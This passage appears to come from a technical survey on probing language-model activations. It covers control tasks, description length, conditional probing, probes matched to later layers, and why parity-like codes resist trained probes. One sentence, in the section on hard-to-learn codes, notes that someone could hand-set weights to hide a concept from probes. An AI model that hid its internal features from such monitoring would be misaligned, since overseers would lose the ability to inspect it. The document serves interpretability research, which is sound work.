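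*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that people often conflate, that a model writes its features into the activations linearly, as a sum of directions, and that a linear map can read them back out. The paper proves a quantitative gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can recover, so linear storage does not guarantee that a linear probe will succeed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that transformers almost certainly have some features that are not linear, although many are approximately linear.

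### Control tasks and selectivity

A broader argument for simple probes is that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. In a control task for part-of-speech tagging, every occurrence of "dog" might be labelled a preposition. The random labels have about the same overall frequencies as the real ones, but no rule of language predicts them, so the probe can only recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

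Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers. The probes on its first contextual layer chose among 45 tags and gave these results.

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not.

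Selectivity can also show that a trained layer adds more than accuracy suggests. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network running on the same word vectors. Selectivity, however, was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied much less on recognising individual words.

Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that a restricted probe can miss information. At predicting which word each word depends on, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.9% and a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.0%. After they tuned both for selectivity, the MLP still scored higher, 92.8% to 91.0%. They conclude that a bilinear function cannot access some of ELMo's information about syntax, so a null result from the simplest probe could be wrong.

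Control tasks remain in use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* used one to reject an apparent success. Its MLP probe put an object's colour among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but it did as well or better with shuffled labels in all six models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will help the model recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this control.

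*Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on the method's assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Its probe, which turns the labelling task into a prompt for the language model, reached 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real tags. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe's success on a control task also depends on the activations it receives, which can make words easy or hard to recognise, so the task partly measures the model.

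A high control score is mildly reassuring when a probe gives a null result. It shows that training could find word identities in the activations and attach labels to them, so the procedure was not completely broken. Training might still have been unable to find the concept in question.

### Description length and the accuracy-complexity frontier

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to achieve it. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of them in a plain code. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.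 With $K$ possible labels and batches ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. If the probe can pick up the concept from a few examples, the code is short. In a second version of the method, Alice sends the probe's weights as well and pays for their length, so a concept that needs only a small probe gets a shorter code. The two versions gave similar results.

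Measuring description length corrected a misleading result from accuracy. On ELMo's input layer, which gives each word a fixed vector, an MLP probe was more accurate on random control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But describing the control labels with the probe took 302 kilobits, while the real ones took only 173. Without a probe, either set took about 5,100. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter description in all ten.

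A null result by this measure means the probe saves no bits compared with using the label frequencies alone. Voita and Titov show that the expected saving cannot exceed the mutual information. A large saving therefore proves that the information is there, but the lack of a saving doesn't limit how much there could be. The measure also counts the bits needed to learn to extract the concept from a limited set of examples. A model's later layers have already been trained on far more data, so a new probe could need many bits to learn to extract a concept that those layers use easily.

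Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue against judging probes by simplicity or accuracy alone. If researchers allow only the simplest probes, the best input for part-of-speech tagging is an arbitrary code that gives each word its own vector. A very simple probe can use little besides a word's identity, and looking words up in a dictionary gets 86% of English tags right. Researchers who pursue only accuracy are just building a good tagger. The paper therefore recommends training many probes and plotting the frontier of those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. One of its measures of complexity is how well the same type of probe can memorise shuffled labels.

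On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fixed word vectors beat BERT's activations at every level of probe complexity. This happened because the task was easy and context hardly mattered, not because BERT lacked syntax. On the harder task of parsing whole sentences in English, the area under BERT's frontier was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fixed vectors from fastText.

A frontier makes a null result more informative because it shows whether performance improves as the probe grows. If performance stays flat over a wide range, that is stronger evidence than one failed probe, though only for the designs in that range.

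### The case for unrestricted probes

A few months before *Pareto Probing*, some of the same researchers had argued against limiting probes to simple ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) define probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and labels. A probe's expected loss never falls below the true conditional entropy, so a probe with a lower expected loss always gives a better estimate. On this definition, researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. Learning the task is also the same as revealing information in the activations, so the worry that a probe has "just learned the task" no longer applies.

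They also dispute the logic of control tasks. Knowing a language includes memorising words, so they see no reason to penalise probes that memorise well. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, which makes control tasks an odd comparison for a task that depends on context.

Their definition has a striking consequence. Assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. This is a mild assumption, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences (the argument ignores rounding). It would then be possible in principle to reconstruct the sentence $S$ from its activations $H$. Since each determines the other, the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

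$$I(S;Y) \ge I(H;Y) \ge I(S;Y)$$

The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. A concept is absent from them only if the sentence contains no information about it, as with the result of a coin toss that the text never mentions. Syntax, topic and sentiment are always present, even in an untrained network, as long as it maps different inputs to different activations. Of the four senses of absence, "absent from the activations" is therefore almost never true of a concept that anyone would probe for.

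From this point of view, a null result is usually a bad estimate, as one of the paper's experiments shows. For parts of speech in Turkish, the best of 50 MLP probes on BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word, while the best probe on fastText vectors left only 0.23. But BERT's activations determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so a perfect probe on BERT's activations would have left at most 0.23 bits. The BERT probe must therefore have missed at least 0.13 bits, apart from sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this gap to the limited training data.

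They also recognise the drawback of their definition. A perfect probe would reveal how much information a sentence contains about its syntax, which is a fact about language and not about BERT. They end by urging researchers to rigorously define how easy information is to extract.

### What a system makes easier to predict

Hewitt accepts the mathematics but concludes that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of a function that assigns each sentence a unique number. The number preserves all the information in the sentence but is useless for working out its grammar. Hewitt proposes instead crediting a system with knowledge of a concept if it makes the concept easier to predict. To test this, a researcher chooses a family of probes and checks whether they predict the concept better from the activations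 than from a baseline, such as the model's input.

Simply subtracting the two scores can produce a false null result. Imagine activations that encode a word's part of speech only when it is not the word's usual one, as when "record" is a verb, and that are zero otherwise. In Hewitt's illustration, a probe gets 75% of the words in a sentence right from fixed word vectors and 25% from these activations. The difference is minus 50 points, although the activations contain exactly what the word vectors lack. Conditional probing solves this by giving the probe both inputs:

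$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;H]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

where $B$ is the baseline and $\mathrm{Perf}$ is any measure of performance. The activations now earn plus 25 points. In the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues, this changed the picture of RoBERTa. Subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing revealed that only the part already available in the input fades, while the part that depends on context lasts much longer.

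Hewitt argues that successful extraction methods only give a lower bound on a network's accessible knowledge, since a better method may always turn up. Failure to extract knowledge therefore does not show that it is absent. Hewitt also sets aside whether the network uses the knowledge in its own predictions, because people fine-tune networks and build them into larger systems, and information that one model does not use may matter in another.

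### Where these views and the matching view part

The table compares three kinds of probe on the same activations, assuming that training always finds the best probe in each family. The matched probe has the same architecture as the model component that comes next.

| Concept and place | Linear | Unrestricted | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether $a = b$, before an MLP block | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
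| Whether $a = b$, before the output map | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Topic of a message, in activations that hold only its encrypted form | Fails | Succeeds | Almost certainly fails |
| A coin toss that the text never mentions | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the first row, a supporter of linear probes is right that the model has not yet computed the equality, and a supporter of matched probes is right that the next block could compute it. They disagree only if the supporter of linear probes also claims that the model can't use the equality. The rarity of nonlinear codes doesn't support that claim, because the linear probe fails here even though the model stores both $a$ and $b$ linearly. At most, the evidence on rarity supports the view that linear probes can find what a model has already computed.

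The matching view and the unrestricted view differ on the encrypted message. No MLP block of ordinary size could decrypt the message, so the information it contains about the topic doesn't affect what the model does next.

Hewitt's lower bound and the matching view's upper bound are compatible because they concern different ways of reading a representation. Hewitt's bound covers any method somebody might invent, and no one can list them all. The matching view's bound concerns only a component of a trained model, which has a known form and a fixed size, so a researcher can in principle try everything it could compute. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't name a correct probe family and say the choice should rest on reasons from outside the theory. The matching view provides such a reason when the question is about one particular model.

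How complex a probe should be also depends on whether the claim is that information is present or absent. A success is easier to credit to the activations when the probe is an MLP with 10 hidden units than when it is a larger one. But the MLP blocks in BERT-base have 3,072 hidden units, so a 10-unit probe's failure is weak evidence of what such a block could read. A more expressive probe is better suited to establishing absence, even though it is less selective.

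In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman argues that a state represents a feature if, among other conditions, the system itself can exploit the state's information. This favours matching the probe to the model's later layers over allowing any outside decoder. But Yetman expects that showing the system can exploit the information will in practice require altering the state and checking whether the system's behaviour changes in a way that fits the state's supposed content, which no probe does by itself.

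## Which of the later layers the probe should match

The absence argument requires the probe family to contain every function the component can compute. But researchers usually want a conclusion about the whole model, which has many components between the probed activations and the output. The language model GPT-J, for example, has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. A probe placed halfway through could be built to match one head, one MLP block, the output map or all 14 remaining layers, and its failure would mean something different in each case.

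### What each component can compute

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's activations as a channel that carries information between layers. Every component takes its input from the channel through one linear map and adds its result back through another. Components differ in what they compute between the two maps.

The output map converts the final vector to output scores with no intermediate step, so a linear probe has exactly the same form if it reads that vector after the model has rescaled it to a standard size.

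An MLP block has one hidden layer. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, writes the version in GPT-2 Small as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ turns 768 numbers into 3,072, $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into 768 numbers. With enough hidden units, a network of this form can approximate any continuous function of one token's vector, so the limit on a block is its width. Balogh also tried to fit polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the nonlinear part of what the trained blocks compute. On the tenth of tokens where that part was largest, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. A polynomial would be a poor copy of either block as a whole, although it might still read one particular concept.

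Many newer models use a gated block, which multiplies two projections of the input. In Llama 3.1, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the block has the form

$$W_{\text{out}}\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x) \circ (W_{\text{in}}x)\big]$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Two gated units are enough to tell whether $a$ equals $b$, because for values of $\pm 1$

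$$\sigma(a)\,b - \sigma(-a)\,b = \big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(-1)\big]\,ab$$

An ungated probe of the same width might also manage this, but it isn't guaranteed to be able to compute everything a gated block can. A probe used to support an absence claim about such a block should therefore include the gate.

An attention head scores pairs of tokens and then copies information between them through a linear map. If token $i$ receives and token $j$ gives, then

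$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score and $A_{ij}$ the resulting attention weight. The matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ is as wide as the activations, but its rank is at most the size of the head, often 64 or 128. A head can therefore compare only that many independent pairs of directions.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example of such comparisons in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". The scores that direct attention to the earlier "Sue" come partly from matching "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and partly from matching two features for the names of aunts and uncles. The cross terms contribute little, so these two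 comparisons alone need a rank of at least 2. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits scores into contributions from separate features, and measures how much of each score those contributions don't explain.

A head's size can limit what it can compute. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) proves that a single head can average the contents of any $q$ chosen tokens only if its size grows at least in proportion to $q$. The paper also shows that, in a sequence of whole numbers, one head with MLPs before and after it can mark every number that belongs to a pair summing to zero modulo some fixed $M$. No single attention layer can do the same for triples unless the number or size of its heads grows polynomially with the length of the sequence. These limits come from attention alone, since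 the proofs let the MLPs compute any function of a single token. A probe head smaller than the model's own can therefore fail at a computation that the model's head can perform.

The table uses the equality example to show how the components differ. One token holds both $a$ and $b$, and a linear readout follows each component.

| Part of the model | Can it tell whether $a = b$? |
|---|---|
| Output map | No |
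| Head with fixed attention weights | No, because it only copies linearly |
| Head with its scores | Yes, if it can choose between tokens |
| MLP block | Yes, with two hidden units |

The third row works because a token can attend to itself, which puts the product $ab$ in the score. The token can then attend to itself when $a$ and $b$ agree and to some other token, such as the first in the text, when they differ. If the two tokens contribute different values, the head's output depends on whether $a$ and $b$ agree. A probe that copies only part of a head can miss this dependence.

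### Why one component is too little

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ sit on one token and the model must answer at a later one. A head at the later token attends to the earlier one with weight $A$, for a reason unrelated to either value (perhaps it always attends to the latest noun). It then adds

$$A\,W_O W_V (a\,u + b\,v) = A\,(a\,u' + b\,v')$$

to the later token's activations, where $u'$ and $v'$ are the new directions for the two values. As long as $u'$ and $v'$ are not parallel, both values have arrived intact. The MLP block at the later token can now compute $A\,|a+b|$ with two ReLU units, and the model can answer correctly every time.

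A probe that copied how this head moves information would be linear and would extract 0 bits about the equality. That result is correct for the head, but extending it to the model would be a mistake, because a component can pass on information in a form it cannot read.

Information can also reach later layers without each component copying it. Components add their output to the activations, so existing information stays until some later layer "actively deletes" it, as Elhage and colleagues put it. If an MLP block is too narrow to read a concept, the concept remains available to the next block.

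Kantamneni and Tegmark found this division of labour in GPT-J, which correctly adds two numbers below 100 in 80.5% of cases. The model represents each number on its own token as a helix, a set of circular coordinates plus a linear one. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that helix into an answer.

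Parity connects this to the equality problem, because the sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd. One of the circular coordinates has period 2, so it is $+1$ for even numbers and $-1$ for odd ones. Any linear readout of the two copied helices gives a score of the form $f(a) + g(b)$. If the numbers are independent and each is even half the time, the best such score is no better than guessing whether the sum is even. A linear probe on the output of the heads that carry the numbers could therefore give a perfect null result for parity just before the MLP blocks compute the sum.

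The token's position matters as much as the layer. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested where Llama-3-8B, an open language model, does mental arithmetic on problems such as $A+B+C$. For nearly half of the model's layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over other problems of the same kind. This kept what the token contributed by itself and erased anything it had picked up about the other numbers. They then let only the last token attend to the others, and only for two layers. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the additions that the full model solved.

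The model therefore doesn't need to compute $A+B$ on any earlier token, although the token for $B$ could have attended to $A$ from the start. A probe for $A+B$ on the $B$ token could fail even if the model adds almost perfectly. The experiment doesn't rule out that the unrestricted model computes $A+B$ on that token anyway. The same shortcut works less well for multiplying two numbers, where it kept only 71% of the model's correct answers.

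Elhage and colleagues believe that some dimensions of an activation are often reserved for information about other tokens. Even a word's own properties may therefore reach the output from another word's position. To support a claim about the model, a probe must take in every token from which information can still reach the output.

Models may also use a concept only in combination with another. When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, certain attention heads scored the color and the fruit directly against each other. One group of heads responded to a match and another to a mismatch. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model retrieved the banana's color and compared it with "yellow", as they had expected. Replacing the yellow features that entered the heads' scores with red ones changed the answer from yes to no.

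Let $c$ be $+1$ for yellow and $-1$ for red, and let $d$ be $+1$ for a banana and $-1$ for a strawberry. The statement is correct when $cd = +1$. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing $cd$ still leaves yellow and red equally likely. A component that outputs only $cd$ therefore gives 0 bits about $c$, even though changing $c$ alone always changes its output. In this case, "could extract nothing" does not imply "uses nothing."

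A probe with freely trained weights can usually avoid this problem by replacing $d$ with a constant. Real heads sometimes do the same. Kamath and colleagues found heads that favored correct answers to a multiple-choice question partly through a constant term in the score. But the attentional probe of Pimentel and colleagues has no bias term, so it can do this only if the activations contain a constant direction. It is safer to give the probe $d$ as an additional input, as in Hewitt's conditional probing, and check whether the activations then reveal $c$.

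Joint use can also mislead researchers about which concept to look for. The same heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to whether "18+5=23" was correct. Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that the model had computed 23 first, and it appeared instead to recognise that 18 and 23 are five apart and to match this with the 5. A researcher who looked for the computed sum before these heads and didn't find it would be right that it was missing, but the model could check the addition without it.

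### Why everything up to the output is too much

These problems are all reasons to use a larger probe. If the probe matches every layer from the activations to the output and receives every token, it can copy values between positions, combine them later and use them jointly. A probe for the activations halfway through GPT-J would need 224 heads and 14 MLP blocks. With such a probe, the first premise would hold for the model as a whole.

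A drawback is that almost nothing would count as absent. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models give different activations to different texts, which earlier work on probing had only assumed. The result holds for randomly initialised models and continues to hold after training. The paper also reports no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. The whole text therefore remains available to the later layers, at least in principle.

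*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which works backwards from the last layer of GPT-2, notes that the correct text is unique but hard to compute efficiently. Recovering the text is much easier from early layers, because their activations still include the vectors for the original tokens unless some layer has removed them. A probe that copied the 27 layers after GPT-J's first could start from something close to the text and learn almost anything that a 27-layer transformer can learn to do with text.

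For example, a probe might be trained to detect whether a review is sarcastic. The first layer has probably computed very little that bears on this, but the probe's copied layers might compute it from the words. The probe's success would correctly show that the later layers could use the concept, but would show nothing about what the first layer had done.

A null result would still be possible for a concept that even a deep stack of layers can't compute. For example, Sanford and colleagues conjecture that even transformers with many layers need to be very large to find matching triples, unless the input contains hints. But they suspect that language rarely poses such problems, and they show that transformers can solve versions in which the matching numbers are close together. A well-trained copy of many layers would therefore rarely fail on the concepts researchers usually probe. Pimentel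 and colleagues warn that a probe family as large as the whole of BERT may make the analysis vacuous, since the limits of the family would matter less than the difficulty of training it.

The conflict between matching the next component and matching everything that remains is greatest in the early layers and disappears at the last layer, where the output map is both. Before the last layer, a researcher can copy the architecture of some of the layers that follow and add a linear readout. A transformer layer leaves the activations unchanged if its output weights are zero, so a probe with three copied layers can do everything that a probe with two can. The fewest copied layers with which the probe succeeds therefore shows how much further computation the concept needs.

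If a probe that matches the next four layers fails to find a concept, this supports the claim that those four layers could not make the concept linearly readable, though the fifth still might. To claim that the concept can't affect the output, a researcher must either match the probe to all the remaining layers or show by other means that nothing after those four layers could recover the concept.

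### A classifier whose later layers read a hidden feature

In a small enough network, copying all the later layers is easy. One such network is the classifier in *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, published in July 2026 by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The classifier answers eight yes/no questions about a short text, such as whether the text mentions food or contains a person's name. After one particular layer, a linear probe can read seven of the answers. Entrants had to find the eighth and explain how the classifier represents it.

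A frozen language model first turns the text into 384 numbers, and five further layers turn these into the eight answers. The puzzle concerns the 64 numbers that the second of these layers produces after its ReLU. Two more hidden layers and a linear output map follow. There are no other tokens and no skip connections, so whatever the classifier uses must pass through these 64 numbers.

The hidden feature is "country", whether the text mentions a country. The classifier answers this question correctly about 96% of the time, so its later layers can certainly read the feature. Probes on the 64 numbers gave these results, where AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random text with a country above a random text without one:

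| Probe for "country" | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.487 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.987 |
| Quadratic, on the eight main directions of variation | 0.973 |
| Square of the projection on one direction | 0.976 |

A linear probe uses the single direction in the last row to detect food. The sign of the projection shows whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country, with a small distance meaning that it does. The two features are practically independent in the data, so the classifier is not using one to predict the other.

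A simplified version puts four equally common kinds of text at four points along this direction:

| Text mentions | Projection $p$ | Country? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $-2$ | No |
| A country only | $-1$ | Yes |
| Food and a country | $+1$ | Yes |
| Food only | $+2$ | No |

A linear score $\alpha p + c$ averages $c$ both for texts with a country and for texts without one. The best linear probe therefore extracts 0 bits, as in the equality example, and its AUC is exactly 0.5.

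If the probe has a single ReLU unit followed by a linear readout, its score can only rise or only fall along $p$, because the unit's output is flat on one side of a threshold and a straight slope on the other. The probe can separate the texts at $+2$ from the rest, or those at $-2$, but it can't give both ends a lower score than the middle. It reaches an AUC of at most 0.75 and recovers at most 0.31 of the one available bit.

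Two units solve the problem by computing $|p|$, just as two units computed $|a+b|$ for the equality. The score $k(1.5 - |p|)$ favours the correct answer by $k/2$ in all four cases, so the probe extracts the full bit as $k$ grows. Neither unit can do this alone, so their outputs must be added. In BlueDot's classifier, the fourth layer does this when it takes a weighted sum of the third layer's units.

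The trained network behaves in the same way. Entrants put linear probes on successive layers, and accuracy for "country" rose from about 43% after the second layer to 96% after the third. Each unit in the third layer responds on one side of a boundary, and a weighted sum of several units recovers the feature. A probe that copied the third layer's units but used them one at a time would underestimate what the classifier can read. The probe also has to copy the linear map that combines the units, which is $W_{\text{out}}$ in a transformer's MLP block.

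BlueDot deliberately built a classifier with an unusual representation, so the puzzle doesn't show how often such representations arise on their own. But it is a clear case of a linear probe failing to find a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly. The MLP probe that succeeded had one hidden layer, while the classifier's later layers include two. If that probe had failed, the classifier could still have been decoding the feature with its second hidden layer.

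## Whether a matched probe can be trained well enough for its failure to count

A probe that copies all of a model's later layers can compute nearly anything that those layers can. But a probe gets harder to train as it copies more of them, and a badly trained probe can fail to detect a concept that the model's own layers extract easily. The absence argument therefore depends on its third premise, that the trained probe performs nearly as well as the best probe in its family.

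### Where a probe's loss comes from

Pimentel and colleagues split the loss that an experimenter measures into four parts. Write $X$ for the activations, $\hat f$ for the trained probe, $L(\hat f)$ for its expected loss on new examples and $\hat L$ for its average loss on the test set. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

$$\hat L = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{family's limit}} + \underbrace{L(\hat f) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)}_{\text{training gap } \delta} + \underbrace{\hat L - L(\hat f)}_{\text{measurement error}}$$

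The irreducible part is the uncertainty that would remain even for a probe with unlimited expressive power. The family's limit and the training gap are never negative. Measurement error can be positive or negative, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

An experiment measures only the sum. Each of the following probes would have a test loss of 1 bit on a balanced yes/no label, the same as guessing.

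| Concept and probe | Irreducible | Family's limit | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss that the text never mentions, any probe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether $a = b$, linear probe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether $a = b$, MLP probe after a failed training run | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The MLP could have extracted the full bit, but nothing in its test loss distinguishes it from the other two.

The split explains why Pimentel and colleagues warn against a probe family as large as BERT, because the training gap would probably outweigh the family's limit. They suggest that a measure that accounts for training set size may be more meaningful for a family that large.

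### Weights and labels

Suppose the activations are 1,024 numbers wide. A standard transformer block has four attention matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 and two MLP matrices of 1,024 by 4,096, which makes $12 \times 1{,}024^2$ weights, ignoring a few small terms. An experimenter might have 5,000 labelled examples.

| Probe | Trainable weights | Weights per label |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,025 | 0.2 |
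| Scores of one attention head of size 64 | 131,072 | 26 |
| One transformer block | 12.6 million | 2,500 |
| Twelve blocks | 151 million | 30,000 |

Even a linear probe has a training gap: its expected loss on new examples is higher than that of the best possible linear probe. With many labels and no penalty on the weights, the gap in nats is approximately the number of weights divided by twice the number of labels. For about 1,000 weights and 5,000 labels, this is 0.10 nats, or 0.15 bits. If the activations carry only 0.1 bits about the concept in linear form, the trained probe will on average do worse on new examples than one that ignores the activations. Penalizing large weights narrows the gap, but it also rules out probes that need large weights.

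Xu and colleagues prove a more general bound on the error that comes from having only a sample. Let $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$ be the V-information computed on $N$ labelled examples, using the members of the family that fit those examples best. If all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2q$

$$\big|I_{\mathcal V} - \hat I_{\mathcal V}\big| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak R_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/q)}{N}}$$

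Here $\mathfrak R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. For many families it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but it stays large for a family that can memorise any labels.

Suppose the predictors never give a label a probability below 1%, so that $B = \ln 100$. With 5,000 labeled examples and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is 0.35 nats, or 0.51 bits, for a label with only one bit of entropy. Reducing it to 0.05 bits would take about 520,000 labeled examples. Since this is a worst-case guarantee, real errors are usually much smaller, but the guarantee can't support a claim that the information is absent based on 5,000 examples.

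The number of weights is only a rough guide to the difficulty. For linear predictors of a numerical target, Xu and colleagues derive an explicit bound that depends on the length of the activation vectors and the permitted size of the weights, but not on the number of weights.

The bound also assumes that training has found the best fit to the sample. The loss on the training labels gives some evidence of whether it has. If the training loss is near zero while the test loss is no better than guessing, the probe has memorised the examples without finding a rule that applies to new ones. If even the training loss is close to guessing, the optimiser has almost certainly failed, because a probe with millions of weights can normally memorise 5,000 labels. Neither result is good evidence that the concept is absent.

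For a small family, such as linear probes, training loss can show that the whole family fails. On any sample, the best-fitting probe has a loss at least as low as that of the probe that would do best on new data. So if a well-optimised linear probe hardly beats predictions based only on label frequencies on its own training data, no linear probe can do much better on new data, apart from ordinary sampling error. This test doesn't work for a matched probe for a large component, because such a probe would fit the training labels whether or not the concept was there.

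### Codes that are easy to express and hard to learn

More labels do not always close the gap. Suppose the activations hold $k$ independent values $b_1, \dots, b_k$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is their product:

$$y = b_1 b_2 \cdots b_k$$

This is a parity code, and the equality of $a$ and $b$ is the case with $k = 2$. A probe that reads all but one of the values, such as 19 of 20, still has even odds of guessing the label. That is no better than a probe that reads none, so training provides no signal that the probe is getting closer.

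The best member of the family can still be quite small. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that $k + 1$ ReLU units in one hidden layer compute the parity of $k$ values exactly, because the parity depends only on the sum of the values, which can take $k + 1$ levels. For a parity over 20 values, 21 units are therefore enough, and the MLP block in the example above has 4,096.

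Data isn't necessarily scarce either. If the experimenter already has the individual values, each labelled example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds which values enter the product. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of candidate values, so 5,000 labels would be ample for 1,024 candidates.

Gradient descent fails on the same problem. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for almost all weights the gradient is exponentially small in $k$, so with a little random noise, training is effectively a random walk. Their proof uses a simplified loss, and with ordinary settings it applies only to parities over hundreds of values. But they note that standard training already fails at moderate sizes in practice.

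Training can be hard even when bad local minima are not the obstacle. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies networks that combine their inputs pairwise along a tree and shows that, for parity over $n$ inputs, bad local minima do not block training. From one half-trained state, however, every downhill path is flat to order $n/2$. With 20 inputs, a step of size 0.1 would change the loss by about $10^{-10}$.

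Transformers have a similar problem with long inputs, which matters for a probe that copies attention and reads every token. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that weights which compute parity at all input lengths exist but fill zero volume in the space of possible weights. The same holds for a function that returns the first bit of the input. Transformers did reliably learn to report which of two symbols was in the majority. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) finds that the loss landscape for parity grows steeper as inputs lengthen, and notes that older recurrent networks learn parity easily. A matched architecture can therefore be harder to train on a given code than a mismatched one.

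Like the probe, the model's later layers learned by gradient descent, so an ordinary model probably does not rely on parities over many values. But the layers that write a code and the layers that read it develop together, and the model gets far more feedback than a probe, which gets only one label per example. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that parity is hard to learn from finite samples when the learner gets no feedback on intermediate steps. A model might have had such feedback for a computation that a probe must learn from final labels alone. Somebody who wanted to hide a concept from probes could also set the model's weights by hand.

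### A training gap measured directly

For real concepts, nobody knows the best probe in the family, so nobody can calculate how far a trained probe falls short of it. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) solved this by creating artificial labels. They randomly labeled each image classifier's answers correct or incorrect, with probabilities set by a known logistic function of the classifier's confidence. That function is the best possible predictor of the labels, so a trained probe's loss can be compared with its loss.

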